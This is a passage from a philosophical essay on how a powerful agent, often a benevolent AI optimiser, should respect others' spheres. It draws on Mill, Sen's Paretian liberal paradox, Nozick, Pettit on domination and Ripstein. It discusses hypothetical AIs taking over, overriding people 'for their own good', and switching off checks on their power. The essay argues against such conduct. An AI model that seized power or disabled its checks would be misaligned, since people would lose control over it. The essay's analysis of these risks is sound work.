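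The "coherent" in coherent extrapolated volition limits the AI to wishes that people would largely agree on. A strong preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI should also need much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent a disastrous one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of an AI that stops paperclippers from eating everyone but doesn't interfere with pizza toppings.

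Yudkowsky doesn't want people to treat each other this way, because he thinks humans are too bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of meddling "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument about the boxes and still disagrees, Yudkowsky says "that settles it".

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to extrapolate everyone's wishes and not just the programmers'. It is fair, it is how the programmers would want others to act in their place, and it avoids behaving as though fate had appointed them to decide humanity's destiny. Arbital adds that it is easier for people to agree on. Alice may want the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's, but she can't give Carol, Dennis and Evelyn a reason to support this unless her wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are. Including everyone is the obvious arrangement for them all to settle on, especially before anyone knows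 what the AI will conclude.

In a footnote, Carlsmith asks what the programmers would gain by including everyone from the start. If they care about fairness, an AI that extrapolated only their values would presumably discover this and include everybody else. If they don't, then on Yudkowsky's view of ethics, including everyone would be a mistake. Part of the answer is that, as in the drowning mother example, the right answer may come too late. Carlsmith also notes that other people can only cooperate with someone they trust not to grab power whenever it looks profitable.

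Carlsmith then asks why the circle should stop at humans. Suppose that by the time the programmers decide, the world already contains many AIs that are at least as intelligent as people, whose interests matter morally, and whose values are very different from ours. Excluding them because they aren't human is prejudice about species. Excluding them because their influence would make the future worse by our lights is a reason that applies to many humans too, and in the limit to everyone except the programmers. (Yudkowsky's advice in 2008 was not to create such AIs until people were much readier. Carlsmith agrees, but suspects that we will need a better plan.)

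### Wei Dai and the value of waiting

In the comments on *Being nicer than Clippy*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, answers that humanity should keep its options open, because we can still share power later if we conclude that we should, but may be unable to get it back once we give it away. Our descendants might study moral philosophy for millions of years and discover what is right, but by then control only a small part of the universe because we gave the rest to AIs with different values. Dai thinks this could be a moral catastrophe.

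Carlsmith replies that the programmers could make the same argument about the rest of humanity. They could empower only themselves, work out what is right, and share power later if sharing turned out to be right. Dai answers that the two cases differ in two ways.

One of Dai's reasons for including all humans is that other people wouldn't trust the programmers to stay uncorrupted, think correctly and share power in the end, so a plan to keep power would invite conflict. Dai adds that including all humans is partly a way of not taking power from them, while Carlsmith is talking about giving AIs more power than they have.

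Mistrust is a weak reason to treat humans and AIs differently. Capable AIs would have just as much reason to doubt a promise that humans will share power in a few million years. It would be safer to ignore AIs too weak to make trouble, but so would ignoring sufficiently weak humans. The contrast between taking and giving is more convincing, though it depends on what the AIs already have. Putting everything under an AI that answers only to humans takes something from AIs that already run their own affairs, but it may only deny a gift to AIs that don't. So the contrast supports protecting what each agent already controls, whatever its species.

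Dai's other asymmetry is that the programmers shouldn't trust themselves. Individuals and small groups who try to solve morality tend to become overconfident or get stuck, and humanity as a whole is arguably the only group that has shown sustained philosophical progress. Another commenter, Tamsin Leake, objected that the programmers could begin with their own extrapolated wishes and then defer to others. Dai replied that they might no longer want to defer once they had the power, and that if they were sure they would, they might as well do so beforehand.

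This is the better of the two asymmetries, and an excellent reason for a small group not to rule. Whether it also justifies leaving out AIs depends on how good they are at philosophy. When the commenter mishka asked why humans should be more likely than AIs to find the right moral theory, Dai replied that AIs had no comparable record. He promised to reconsider if that changed, provided the AIs were reasoning correctly and not just being persuasive. That exchange was in 2024, and his reason could stop holding as AIs improve. Even while it holds, people could give AIs a share of power without trusting their philosophy, or just listen to their arguments.

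Keeping options open also doesn't require one party to hold all the resources. Humans and AIs could leave most distant resources undivided while both keep thinking, which would protect Dai's future philosophers without assuming they will all be human.

Dai gave mishka another reason for excluding AIs, which is that morality may be partly subjective. If so, AIs could reason perfectly well and still reach different conclusions from ours, and from our perspective it would be right to follow our own. Unlike the worries about trust and competence, this argument excludes AIs because their values differ from ours. But if humans also reach different conclusions on reflection, "our own" no longer refers to a single set of values, and the programmers can again use the argument to exclude everyone else.

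## Spheres and preferences about other people's lives

People who will never agree about what is valuable can still live alongside each other if each controls some part of the world. Carlsmith illustrates this with an imaginary group, the "humans-who-like-paperclips", who appeared in the 1960s in a society much like ours and have been growing in number since. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to use their money to make paperclips. They fill their backyards and garages with neat stacks of boxes, and the richer ones own warehouses.

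Most neighbours would find this odd and do nothing about it. A liberal would ask whether the group breaks any laws or hurts anyone, and if not, would leave them to their paperclips as readily as Maria to her stamps. Yet their values are about as strange as those of the paperclipper in stories about AI. What makes that paperclipper frightening is that it takes other people's steel, and eventually other people. (The case gets harder if the group lawfully comes to own most of the world's resources.)

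The verdict comes easily because nobody doubts that the backyards are theirs. Often it is much less obvious what belongs to whom.

### Drawing the line

Economists can make the idea of a sphere more exact by describing a state of society as a list. One entry covers public matters, such as the number of hospital beds, and each of the others covers one person's private matters, such as the colour of her bedroom walls. My sphere is the entry that I get to fill in. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, uses such lists to study rights.

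A *meddling preference* is a preference between two lists that differ only in someone else's entry. For example, Ben has one if he would prefer Ann's bedroom to be white, with nothing else in the world changed. Such preferences aren't shameful, and architects must have many of them, but acting on one without permission is a problem.

The lists don't show which matters belong in each person's entry. The best-known attempt to settle this is the *harm principle*. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that people may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others. That person's own good isn't a sufficient reason. Mill meant the principle only for adults in what he considered civilised societies.

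A person's own body is the best candidate for a sphere. She may refuse an operation that everyone thinks would do her good, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her even if she recovers. But someone with an infectious disease who boards a crowded train is also only moving her own body. So it is better to think of a sphere as a set of decisions than as a region of space in which a person may do anything. The set includes whether to have the operation but not whether to infect the other passengers.

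The harm principle can't settle questions about property on its own, because it doesn't determine who owns what. If I ride off on your bicycle, I harm you, but if the bicycle is mine and you have been borrowing it, you have no complaint, even though you lose the use of it either way. Mill didn't try to derive every economic freedom from his principle either. He thought society had authority over trade, and in *On Liberty* he defended free trade on separate grounds, mainly that competition between sellers makes goods cheap and good.

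Offence is a kind of suffering, and some people suffer a great deal from knowing what their neighbours do. If this suffering counted as harm, anyone could veto a neighbour's choices by being upset enough. Mill thought that one person's offence at another's opinion counts no more against the other's attachment to it than a thief's desire for a purse counts against the owner's desire to keep it. He did allow society to forbid some acts in public that it should tolerate in private. That seems reasonable, since people can avoid seeing what others do in private.

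Children are a harder case, because they aren't part of a parent's sphere in the way a garden is, but somebody has to make decisions for them. In a comment on *Being nicer than Clippy*, a reader called tailcalled points out that parents tell children what to eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated, often against their will. The idea of boundaries doesn't easily distinguish this from abuse. In practice people distinguish the two by harm, but they disagree about what counts as harm. One could say that parents act as trustees for a child until she can decide for herself. This allows vaccination and rules out abuse, but a trustee still needs some idea of what is good for the child. Carlsmith expects a similar difficulty if people become able to use their home computers to create minds that suffer, since owning the computer wouldn't entitle anyone to torture the mind.

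### Almost everything affects someone

Tailcalled also mentions buildings that block sunlight, a common complaint against new housing. Suppose Ann adds a storey to her house and Ben's tomatoes die in the shade. She has harmed him even though she built only on her own land. Whether or not Ben can forbid the storey, one of them gets some control over the other's property, either Ben over Ann's roof or Ann over Ben's light.

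Critics of Mill have turned cases like this into a general objection. Almost everything a person does affects someone else, including her choice of job, her religion and whom she marries. If every bad effect is a harm, almost nothing is left in her sphere. If only *wrongful* effects are harms, we need a theory of rights to identify them, and that theory then sets the limits of her sphere, which Mill meant the harm principle to do.

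Mill could accept much of this. He wrote that he was concerned with the interests that law or tacit understanding ought to treat as rights. He also wrote that someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession does not wrong the losers, although they suffer. So a liberal who follows him needs a theory of rights, though even an incomplete one can rule some things out.

Some effects on a person depend entirely on that person's opinion. Ben's tomatoes die whatever he thinks about architecture, whereas the paperclips next door bother him only because he would prefer his neighbour to have another hobby. A liberal can refuse to count a loss that consists only of a frustrated meddling preference and still leave the dispute about sunlight open. This also helps with tailcalled's worry that an AI in charge of protecting boundaries would encourage people to describe whatever they wanted as a boundary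 violation. It answers the prisoner's complaint about peaceful paperclippers too, since his only loss is that he would rather they lived differently.

Sunlight needs a different reply, because several rules could work. In England, a building that has had light through its windows for twenty years can acquire a legal right to it, while in other places planners decide case by case. Ann and Ben could live under either rule if they knew about it before Ann built. A boundary shouldn't be ignored just because it could have been drawn elsewhere, least of all by whoever would gain from ignoring it.

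Deciding which matters to leave to individuals is a political task. In *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) contrast the colour of a shirt, which everyone is content to leave to the wearer, with smoking in a public place where people haven't yet agreed whether the smoker or the non-smoker has priority. They quote the economist Michael Farrell, who thought that how much to leave to individuals "is likely to remain a major political issue". They propose that people rank procedures together with results, so that a society could choose its rights before knowing its members' particular wants. The paper works out when a rule for combining such rankings can leave everyone in charge of purely private matters.

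A strong agent therefore can't settle a boundary dispute by announcing where the boundary runs. It is a party to the dispute, and being stronger doesn't make it a better judge of how much light Ben should have.

### Preferences that shouldn't count

When a utilitarian adds up everyone's preferences, enough strangers could outweigh Maria's wish to keep her stamp room. Protecting her requires deciding beforehand which preferences should count. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, about what goods and opportunities I get, from *external* preferences, about what other people get. He argued that a utilitarian who wants to treat people as equals should count only personal preferences.

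Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty people want to swim and fifty want to see plays. Another twenty would use neither, but they prefer the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts everyone, the pool wins by sixty to fifty. If it leaves out external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, the theatre wins by fifty to forty. Dworkin thought that including the admirers counts the swimmers twice, once for their own wishes and again for other people's wishes on their behalf. He was more worried about prejudice. If white citizens want black citizens to have less, and those preferences are counted, then what black citizens get depends on other people's contempt. Since voters don't separate their external preferences from their personal ones, Dworkin concluded that people need rights that a majority can't override.

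The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that nobody gets counted twice. The twenty admirers are twenty different people with one preference each, and leaving those preferences out means not counting the admirers at all. Hart also denied that the wrong in restricting someone's liberty must lie in contempt or inequality. A majority may forbid a way of life because they think it is mistaken, without thinking less of the people who live that way. Those people can still complain that they have lost their freedom.

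Hart's second point seems especially important for a powerful agent that meddles with good intentions. The optimiser that wants to replace Maria's stamps with Mozart doesn't despise her. It may rate her happiness as highly as anyone else's and see the change as a favour.

Dworkin's distinction also doesn't quite match the boundary of a sphere. The hope that strangers on another continent have enough to eat is an external preference, but it would be strange to give it no weight. The passers-by who want roses in place of Maria's stamp room would enjoy looking at the roses themselves, so their preference is personal and counts under Dworkin's rule, although satisfying it means taking over her house. A paperclipper may likewise want our steel and have no view about how our lives should go. Protecting a sphere therefore requires excluding some personal preferences too.

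In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, which covers preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill between members of a moral community. Someone with hostile feelings remains a member, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim on the others' help. This rules out the preferences of the crowd of sadists who want Maria to suffer, but not those of the optimiser, whose wish to improve her musical taste is benevolent.

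### Sen's theorem

Meddling preferences cause trouble even if nobody adds up utilities. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that they can bring respect for private choices into conflict with the *Pareto principle*, which forbids choosing one option when everyone prefers another that is available. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered rules that take everybody's ranking of the options and select at least one option for society. He set three conditions:

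- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the rule never selects y when x is available.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each *decisive* over at least one pair of options. Being decisive over x and y means that the rule never selects whichever of the two this person likes less while the other is available.

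The pairs are meant to be private matters. In passages that Suzumura quotes, Sen mentions having pink or white walls, and sleeping on one's back or belly. The theorem is that no rule satisfies all three conditions.

Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a lewd person. In option *a* the prude reads it, in *b* the lewd person reads it, and in *c* no one does. The prude ranks the options *c*, *a*, *b*. As Econlib tells the story, he would like nobody to read the book, but would read it himself if someone had to, since he thinks the lewd person reading it would do more damage. The lewd person ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*. He would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy the thought of the prude reading it even more.

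| Options | Which comes first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | c | The prude decides whether he reads it |
| b and c | b | The lewd person decides whether he reads it |
| a and b | a | Both prefer it |

So society ranks c above a, a above b, and b above c, which is a cycle. Whichever option the rule selects, society ranks another available option above it.

The result holds beyond the example of the book. The general proof starts with two people, 1 and 2, who are each decisive over a pair of alternatives. In each of three cases, some set of rankings leaves the rule with nothing to select.

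1. Both are decisive over the same pair, x and y. Let person 1 prefer x and person 2 prefer y. Person 1 rules out y, and person 2 rules out x.
2. The pairs share one option. Person 1 is decisive over x and y, and person 2 over x and z. Let person 1 rank them x, y, z, let person 2 rank them y, z, x, and let everyone else prefer y to z. Person 1 rules out y, person 2 rules out x, and the Pareto principle rules out z. (In the book example, x is c, y is a and z is b.)
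3. The pairs have nothing in common. Person 1 is decisive over x and y, and person 2 over z and w. Let person 1 rank them w, x, y, z, let person 2 rank them y, z, w, x, and let everyone else prefer w to x and y to z. Person 1 rules out y, person 2 rules out w, and the Pareto principle rules out both x and z.

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to select something in each case, and the other two conditions leave it nothing. That completes the proof.

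Both readers have meddling preferences. Options b and c differ only in whether the lewd person reads the book, and the prude prefers c. Options a and c differ only in whether the prude reads it, and the lewd person prefers a. If each cared only about his own reading, the prude would object only to a, the lewd person would like b best, and the rule could select b without breaking any condition.

An optimiser can use the theorem's Pareto principle to defend a change only when everyone prefers it, including the people whose lives would be rearranged. The example of the book seems to offer such a case. If two people make their own choices, the lewd person reads the book and the prude doesn't, although both would have preferred the reverse. A powerful outsider who forced the prude to read it could say that it was only doing what everyone wanted. The prisoner can't say this, because the slow aliens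 don't want him to take over. Even when an outsider thinks that everyone would prefer a change, it can usually ask them.

### Trading rights and discounting preferences

Sen concluded that someone with liberal values may have to give up the Pareto principle. Other writers have tried to keep the principle by changing what it means to have a right. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that people could bargain their rights away. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes this as a system of "alienable" rights, which a person can give up but which otherwise make him decisive over certain options.

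On Gibbard's proposal, the prude considers what would happen if he used his right to move society from a to c. The lewd person would then use his own right to move it from c to b, which the prude likes least. So the prude waives his right and reads the book. The lewd person has no similar reason to waive his, and the result is a, which both prefer to b.

Each of them would do better by breaking the bargain, since the prude would rather not read the book and the lewd person would rather read it. Suzumura mentions that another writer had noticed the resemblance to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating although both would gain from cooperation. To enforce the bargain, someone would have to check that the prude really was reading, which would intrude on his private life instead of protecting it.

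Gibbard's proposal also depends on people waiving a right even when using it would leave them no better and no worse off. Jerry Kelly thought it more sensible for them to waive it only when using it would make them worse off. Suzumura proved that if people follow Kelly's version, no rule can respect their rights for every combination of rankings, even if it doesn't have to satisfy the Pareto principle.

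Under tradeable rights, a strong agent with meddling preferences may buy what it wants but not take it. It can offer Maria money to give up her stamps, and if she refuses, she keeps them. Threats complicate this, because people waive rights when they fear what others would do if they insisted. An agent that threatened to burn down Maria's house could get her stamps while paying little or nothing. Gibbard avoids this by considering only moves that other people have a right to make, or that everyone prefers. This rules out burning down the house, but the rule can't physically stop an agent strong enough to do it.

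In 1975 the mathematician Julian Blau suggested discounting *meddlesome* preferences. Being meddlesome in his sense takes more than having a view about someone else's walls: a person must oppose another's private choice more strongly than he cares about his own. We can sometimes tell this from rankings alone. The prude puts c first, a second and b last, so his preference for c over b, which concerns the lewd person's reading, must be stronger than his preference for c over a, which concerns his own. The lewd person is meddlesome for a similar reason.

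Once both count as meddlers, one could disregard their shared preference for a over b, and society would select b. Alternatively, one could suspend their rights and keep the Pareto principle, which rules out only b. The prude might then have to read the book because he has strong opinions about what his neighbour reads, which seems a harsh punishment. *The Distribution of Rights in Society*, a response to Gibbard and Blau, finds neither proposal completely satisfactory, but admits that its own also has deficiencies.

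If one disregards the shared preference, a strong agent can't appeal to its meddlesome preferences even when everyone else has such preferences too. But the agent may not accept that its preferences are meddlesome, and an agent that cares intensely about its own affairs can easily pass Blau's test.

Sen later proposed that the meddler should discount his own meddling preferences. In Suzumura's reconstruction, each person has a full ranking and decides which parts of it he wants society to count. A *liberal* claims only the parts that fit with other people's preferences about their own spheres. Suppose the prude is a liberal. Each person's preference about his own reading puts b above c and c above a. The prude keeps his claim for c over a, which is about his own reading, and stops claiming c over b and a over b. His preferences haven't changed, but there is no longer a unanimous claim for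 a over b, so society can select b.

Suzumura shows that a single liberal is enough to make the conditions compatible, provided that people's rights don't already conflict with each other. One is enough because a unanimous claim needs everybody. Of all the proposals, this is the closest to the restraint that Carlsmith recommends. A strong agent can go on thinking that Maria would be better off with Mozart without wanting that opinion to decide what she listens to. But this protects Maria only if the strong agent is the liberal. If she is the only liberal on the street, the logical problem disappears, but the agent can still break down her door.

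### Rights that fix the options

Robert Nozick denied that rights are part of a social ranking. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in a passage that Suzumura quotes, he wrote that exercising rights "fixes some features of the world". A social ranking then applies only to the choices that remain, if any. Once Nozick has decided to live in Massachusetts, society can't choose a future in which he lives in New York, however many people would like that. Similarly, if the prude declines to read the book, option a is ruled out, even though it was the most popular.

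Nozick's view changes the argument for takeover because the agent may rank worlds however it likes, but may choose only from those left after others have made the choices that are theirs. Discovering a much better use for Maria's house doesn't justify taking it, because a score of 100 matters only if the option is still open. This protects people more securely than a penalty for using force, which a high enough score could always outweigh. But it protects only people who actually have the rights in question.

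Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura make a similar idea more precise. They describe rights with a *game form*, which lists the players, the moves open to each and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not what the players want. Having a right means being free to choose among one's permitted moves, while others must keep to their own.

They use an example about shirts to show why this is better than saying that a person is decisive over certain outcomes. Ann likes to match and Ben likes to be different. Each owns a white shirt and a blue one, and each picks without knowing what the other will do. Ann would most like both shirts to be white, then both blue, then hers blue and his white, and last hers white and his blue. She wears blue to avoid her worst outcome. Ben's worst outcome is for both to wear blue, so he wears white. Ann would have preferred both white, which differs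 from the actual result only in her own shirt. If she were decisive over that pair, this result would violate her right, although nobody interfered with her choice. In a game form, the result doesn't violate her right, because she was free to choose her shirt.

Game forms also cover rights that don't depend on what the holder wants. For example, the state shouldn't arrest people without a warrant, even if they want it to. Suzumura and his coauthors give the example of a Hindu who hopes for martyrdom. A government that executed him for his religion would violate his rights, even if it did so because he wanted it to.

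In their party example of a game form, a host may invite a guest or not, and an invited guest may accept or decline. A guest *can* also force their way in with a gun, but that isn't a permitted move. Similarly, getting stronger expands what an agent can do without expanding what it may do. The argument from wanting a different world works only if an agent may do whatever it can do.

Neither Nozick's view nor game forms remove the conflict with the Pareto principle. The lewd person still reads the book, even though both people would prefer the prude to read it. Gotoh and colleagues note that later writers have proved versions of Sen's result for game forms, and Mapping Ignorance reports a newer generalisation by the philosopher Hun Chung, which allows people to understand the same events differently. Changing the account of freedom doesn't help much either. *The impossibility of a Paretian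 republican* finds a version of the paradox in Philip Pettit's theory, on which being free means nobody has unchecked power over you.

A liberal can accept this. An outcome that everyone ranks lower is a real loss, but if they rank it lower only because they want to run each other's lives, perhaps no one should be forced to prevent it.

Sen had a more serious complaint about game forms. He agreed with Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura that how a society decides which moves to permit is an important question, but they had set it aside. He warned against being too impressed by a game form's structure without examining its contents. A rulebook that permits the strongest player to take over Maria's house is also a game form. If the strongest player writes the rulebook, the distinction between what it can do and what it may do doesn't protect her.

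## Interference and domination

If the strongest player writes the rulebook, Maria keeps her house only as long as that player lets her. Even if it lets her keep the house all her life, *republicans* (named after the Roman Republic, not the American party) would say she has a complaint. Their usual example is a slave whose kindly master never gives him an order and lets him go wherever he likes. The slave still has a master, so he isn't free in the Roman sense, which the political philosopher Philip Pettit explained to the magazine Persuasion as not having a "boss".

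Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that someone interferes with your choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. They *dominate* you if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not they ever do. Suppose an employer can sack people for their political opinions but lets everyone speak freely at election time. He still dominates them, because they speak only with his permission. Pettit calls such power "arbitrary", meaning only that nothing checks it, so the employer may have excellent reasons for using it or not.

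Nearly everyone has some power of this kind, such as the power to take the last seat in a café. Pettit therefore applies the serious complaint only to the *basic liberties*, the choices that matter most for living well in a particular society, such as where people live, whom they associate with and how they run their own affairs. He suggests that people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere.

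Interference without domination is also possible. In an example of Pettit's that Hamilton repeats in *Digital Domination* (2025), an alcoholic may be grateful to someone for locking the drinks cupboard. If the alcoholic asked for this and can ask for the key back, the other person is interfering on the alcoholic's own terms and so does not dominate him.

Pettit thinks that law can work in a similar way if the people subject to it share control over it. They would have to deny the state three powers: to keep people in the country against their will, to treat like cases differently, and to impose whatever general laws it pleases. A right to leave deals with the first, independent courts help with the second, and elections and rights of protest with the third. None of this gives Maria a personal veto. If the state builds a prison next to her garden, she should have good reason to think that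 she was just unlucky, because the proper procedure would have picked the same site even if no official disliked her. (Whether this would satisfy someone who rejects the whole procedure is a further question.)

### Being one's own master

Kantians reach a similar position from the idea that each person has a right to be independent of other people's choices. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, concludes from this that others may not force you into an arrangement even if it would benefit you.

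In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein imagines someone who lets himself into your house while you are out and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets, damages nothing and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, and may never find out, but he has still used your house for a purpose you didn't choose. Ripstein concludes that the harm principle overlooks a familiar kind of wrong. The intruder seems to wrong you just as much if he also mends a dripping tap before he leaves.

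As Mill recognised, people can also lose out without being wronged. Suppose Maria has been saving up for a rare stamp and a richer collector buys it first. Ripstein says such a purchase dashes other people's hopes but puts them under no new obligation. They already had to leave the stamp alone when it belonged to the seller.

He also takes from Kant the claim that one person's decision can't by itself bind anyone else, "no matter how good and right-loving" people are. So when Ann and Ben disagree about sunlight, they need institutions that can decide for both of them.

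In *Kant, Ripstein and the circle of freedom*, Laura Valentini objects that this account of freedom is circular. Independence is supposed to ground all our rights, but we can't tell whether someone has violated it until we know what those rights are. The richer collector leaves Maria independent only because the stamp wasn't hers yet. The objection seems correct about property. A Kantian can reply that people have bodies before they have any laws, and that shared institutions must settle most other boundaries. This reply no longer derives every boundary from independence alone, but it still rules out a strong agent setting the boundaries by itself.

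### Three benevolent optimisers

Suppose the optimiser has become so good at choosing hobbies that everyone it rearranges is later glad. It could treat Maria in three ways.

| What the optimiser does | Pettit | Ripstein |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces her stamps without asking | Interference and domination | A wrong, although she gains |
| Could replace them at any time, but never does | Domination without interference | No wrongful act yet, but her rights are insecure |
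| Replaces them only if she doesn't use her veto | No domination, if the veto is effective | No wrong, if she has really agreed |

The two views differ most over the optimiser that does nothing. Pettit holds that Maria already has a complaint against it. On the Kantian view, the optimiser hasn't yet wronged her, but rights are supposed to be enforceable, and she can't enforce hers against something so strong. She and the optimiser therefore need a common authority, and it would be wrong for the optimiser to refuse one.

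The veto protects Maria only if the optimiser can't override it. If the optimiser could override it but habitually respects it, she is back in the second case. She also has to know what the optimiser is planning, and it mustn't mislead her about the alternatives, since Pettit counts that as interference. A Kantian may not treat silence as consent either, because someone who doesn't object to a stranger's nap only because she wasn't told about it hasn't agreed to it.

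### For her own good

*Paternalism* means overriding people's choices for their own good. It often accompanies domination, but paternalism depends on the reason for interfering, while domination depends on who controls the power to interfere. A kindly master who never interferes with his slave dominates him without being paternalistic. A law that makes people wear seat belts is paternalistic, but it doesn't dominate them if they share control over it in the way Pettit describes.

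An agent may also interfere simply because it wants a different world. If the optimiser takes Maria's stamps because it thinks she would be happier with Mozart, she can answer that it is wrong about her, and it has a reason to listen. The paperclipper that takes her steel doesn't care whether she is happy, so telling it that she will be miserable gives it no reason to stop. The prisoner on the planet of peaceful paperclippers might convert the factories because he thinks the inhabitants would be better off having fun, or simply because he likes fun.

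Kant, in *On the common saying* (1793), imagined a government that treats its subjects as a father treats his children. The subjects would have to rely on the ruler's judgement about how they should be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant called even a benevolent government of this kind "the greatest conceivable despotism". A wiser ruler would make fewer mistakes about his subjects' happiness, and a kinder one would be less likely to stop caring about it, but they would depend on him just as much.

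Kant didn't extend independence very far. In the same essay he denied the vote to women. He also denied it to servants and even barbers, because he thought people who sold their labour weren't their own masters. A republican today would be more likely to conclude that such workers need better protection from their employers.

### If the master never would

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that Pettit misdescribes what makes a slave unfree. On their view, other people make you less free by preventing you from doing things, and their unused power matters only to the extent that they are likely to use it. They can still explain why most slaves are very unfree. A slave who has to flatter his master to keep his dinner cannot both speak his mind and eat, and this is true even if he always flatters and the master never punishes him. Kramer adds the case of a gentle giant who could easily overpower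 his neighbours but wants only to keep to himself. It is hard to believe that he makes them less free by living nearby.

Suppose a kindly master has a 1 in 1,000 chance of interfering with his slave this year, while Maria, who lives under good laws, has a 1 in 50 chance of meeting a burglar. If only probabilities matter, and both intrusions would be equally bad, the slave is better off than Maria in this respect. Pettit accepts that people should worry about interference in proportion to its probability. But he thinks the slave has a separate reason for concern, because the master already has power over him.

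Unlike the slave, Maria can also call the police, and Carter and Kramer can include this among the things she is free to do. The remaining disagreement is about a master who is certain never to interfere and demands nothing in return. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit allows an inner restraint to reduce domination only if it disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. This position is awkward, because it isn't obvious why it should matter so much whether the giant can't bring himself to hurt anyone because he is ill or because he is good.

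For an optimiser, the choice between these views makes less practical difference than it seems to. An optimiser with great power can keep it for a long time, so small risks add up. If it has a 1 per cent chance each year of deciding to interfere, it has about an even chance of doing so within seventy years. Its subjects would also have to estimate this risk, probably from what the optimiser chose to show them. So Carter and Kramer, too, have good reasons to want checks on it.

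### Superiors and possible gangs

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper complaint about slavery is that it puts another person above you. As Pettit explains the view, unequal power puts you below someone only if at least one of you responds to it in certain ways. For example, they may use the power or welcome having it, or you may feel afraid, or grateful for mild treatment. Kolodny finds the inequality less objectionable when it is brief, limited or easy to escape.

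Pettit replies with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald has power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her and regretted the power the law gave him, Kolodny's complaint would disappear even though the law stayed the same. Nora could also remove the complaint by becoming defiant, and Pettit thinks this makes her partly to blame if she doesn't. Kolodny does support legal protection in marriage, so he wouldn't tell Nora to rely on attitudes alone. But she seems to have a reason to want a different law even if Torvald never gives her cause to use it.

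Kolodny also holds that only individual, natural persons can rank above each other. A company or a government can't be anyone's superior, though the people who run it can be. A machine that ran Maria's life would presumably not be her superior either. She would surely have a complaint against it, but the complaint would then have to be about something other than rank.

His other objection is that if the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, nobody could ever escape it. Any ten of Maria's neighbours could overpower her if they joined forces, so they would already dominate her. Giving the people the power to restrain the state doesn't help, because they could then turn on her themselves.

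Pettit argues that a group that might form isn't yet an agent with power over anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. Students could chase their professor out of the classroom if they all rose at once, but they don't have power over the professor because none of them has much reason to expect the others to join in. When a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, the diners already have power over him because each can count on the other diners and the staff to help throw him out. Pettit compares citizens who restrain their government to drivers who follow the rules of the road. The rules give drivers a common plan for avoiding collisions, but not for attacking cyclists.

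This reply works for loose crowds but is less comforting for an unpopular minority, whose neighbours may know that they would support each other. Pettit accepts that a café full of hostile racists can dominate a customer in this way. The reply does not excuse an optimiser, which is a single agent that knows what it can do and doesn't need anyone to join in.

### What a powerful agent owes

The gentle giant did nothing wrong by growing, and it would be strange for the state to weaken him or to silence unusually persuasive people. Pettit points out that a complaint about injustice needn't accuse anyone of causing it, and can be addressed to whoever is able to put things right. On this approach, having great power needn't be wrong in itself, but its holder can do wrong by refusing to accept limits on it.

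A promise to use the power gently isn't enough, since slaves whose masters promise to behave well are still slaves. Writing the promise down may help a little. Frank Lovett, another republican, once argued that a ruling group would dominate others less if it published rules, even ones that favoured itself, and let independent judges enforce them than if it acted on whim. He allowed that if apartheid's officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, it might have stopped being domination, though it would still have been oppressive. Pettit asks for more, because the people under such rules have no control over them. If the optimiser publishes a timetable for entering Maria's house, she can plan her week around the visits, but she still can't keep the optimiser out.

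A very strong agent is hard to bind, because a check doesn't constrain an agent that can switch it off. The agent has to give other people something it can't easily take back, such as the means to stop it. It can also divide its power between bodies that restrain each other, as many constitutions do. But dividing power isn't enough without common rules. Two equally matched gunslingers can each shoot the other at will, which Andreas Schmidt describes as mutual domination. Two optimisers might also agree to divide Maria's street between them.

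Letting people leave is another safeguard. A worker who could get an equally good job tomorrow has little to fear from her boss, unless the boss also controls the other jobs. Children and patients often can't leave, and they need someone stronger to look after them. A nurse who cleans a wound could infect it instead, and taking away her access to the patient would prevent the care as well as the harm. Laws against abuse, enforced by other people, let her do her job but expose her to punishment if she misuses her position.

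### Platforms, assistants and AI parents

Hamilton argues that technology companies already dominate people through the algorithms behind social media and advertising. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices don't spoil his partner's surprise. Nobody has interfered with the man, but he has changed his behaviour because of what the algorithm might do. The example is rather weak, because opening a private window takes only a few seconds. Hamilton's political example is better. A company that decides what millions of voters see may be able to influence an election, and a single country may struggle to hold a multinational company to account.

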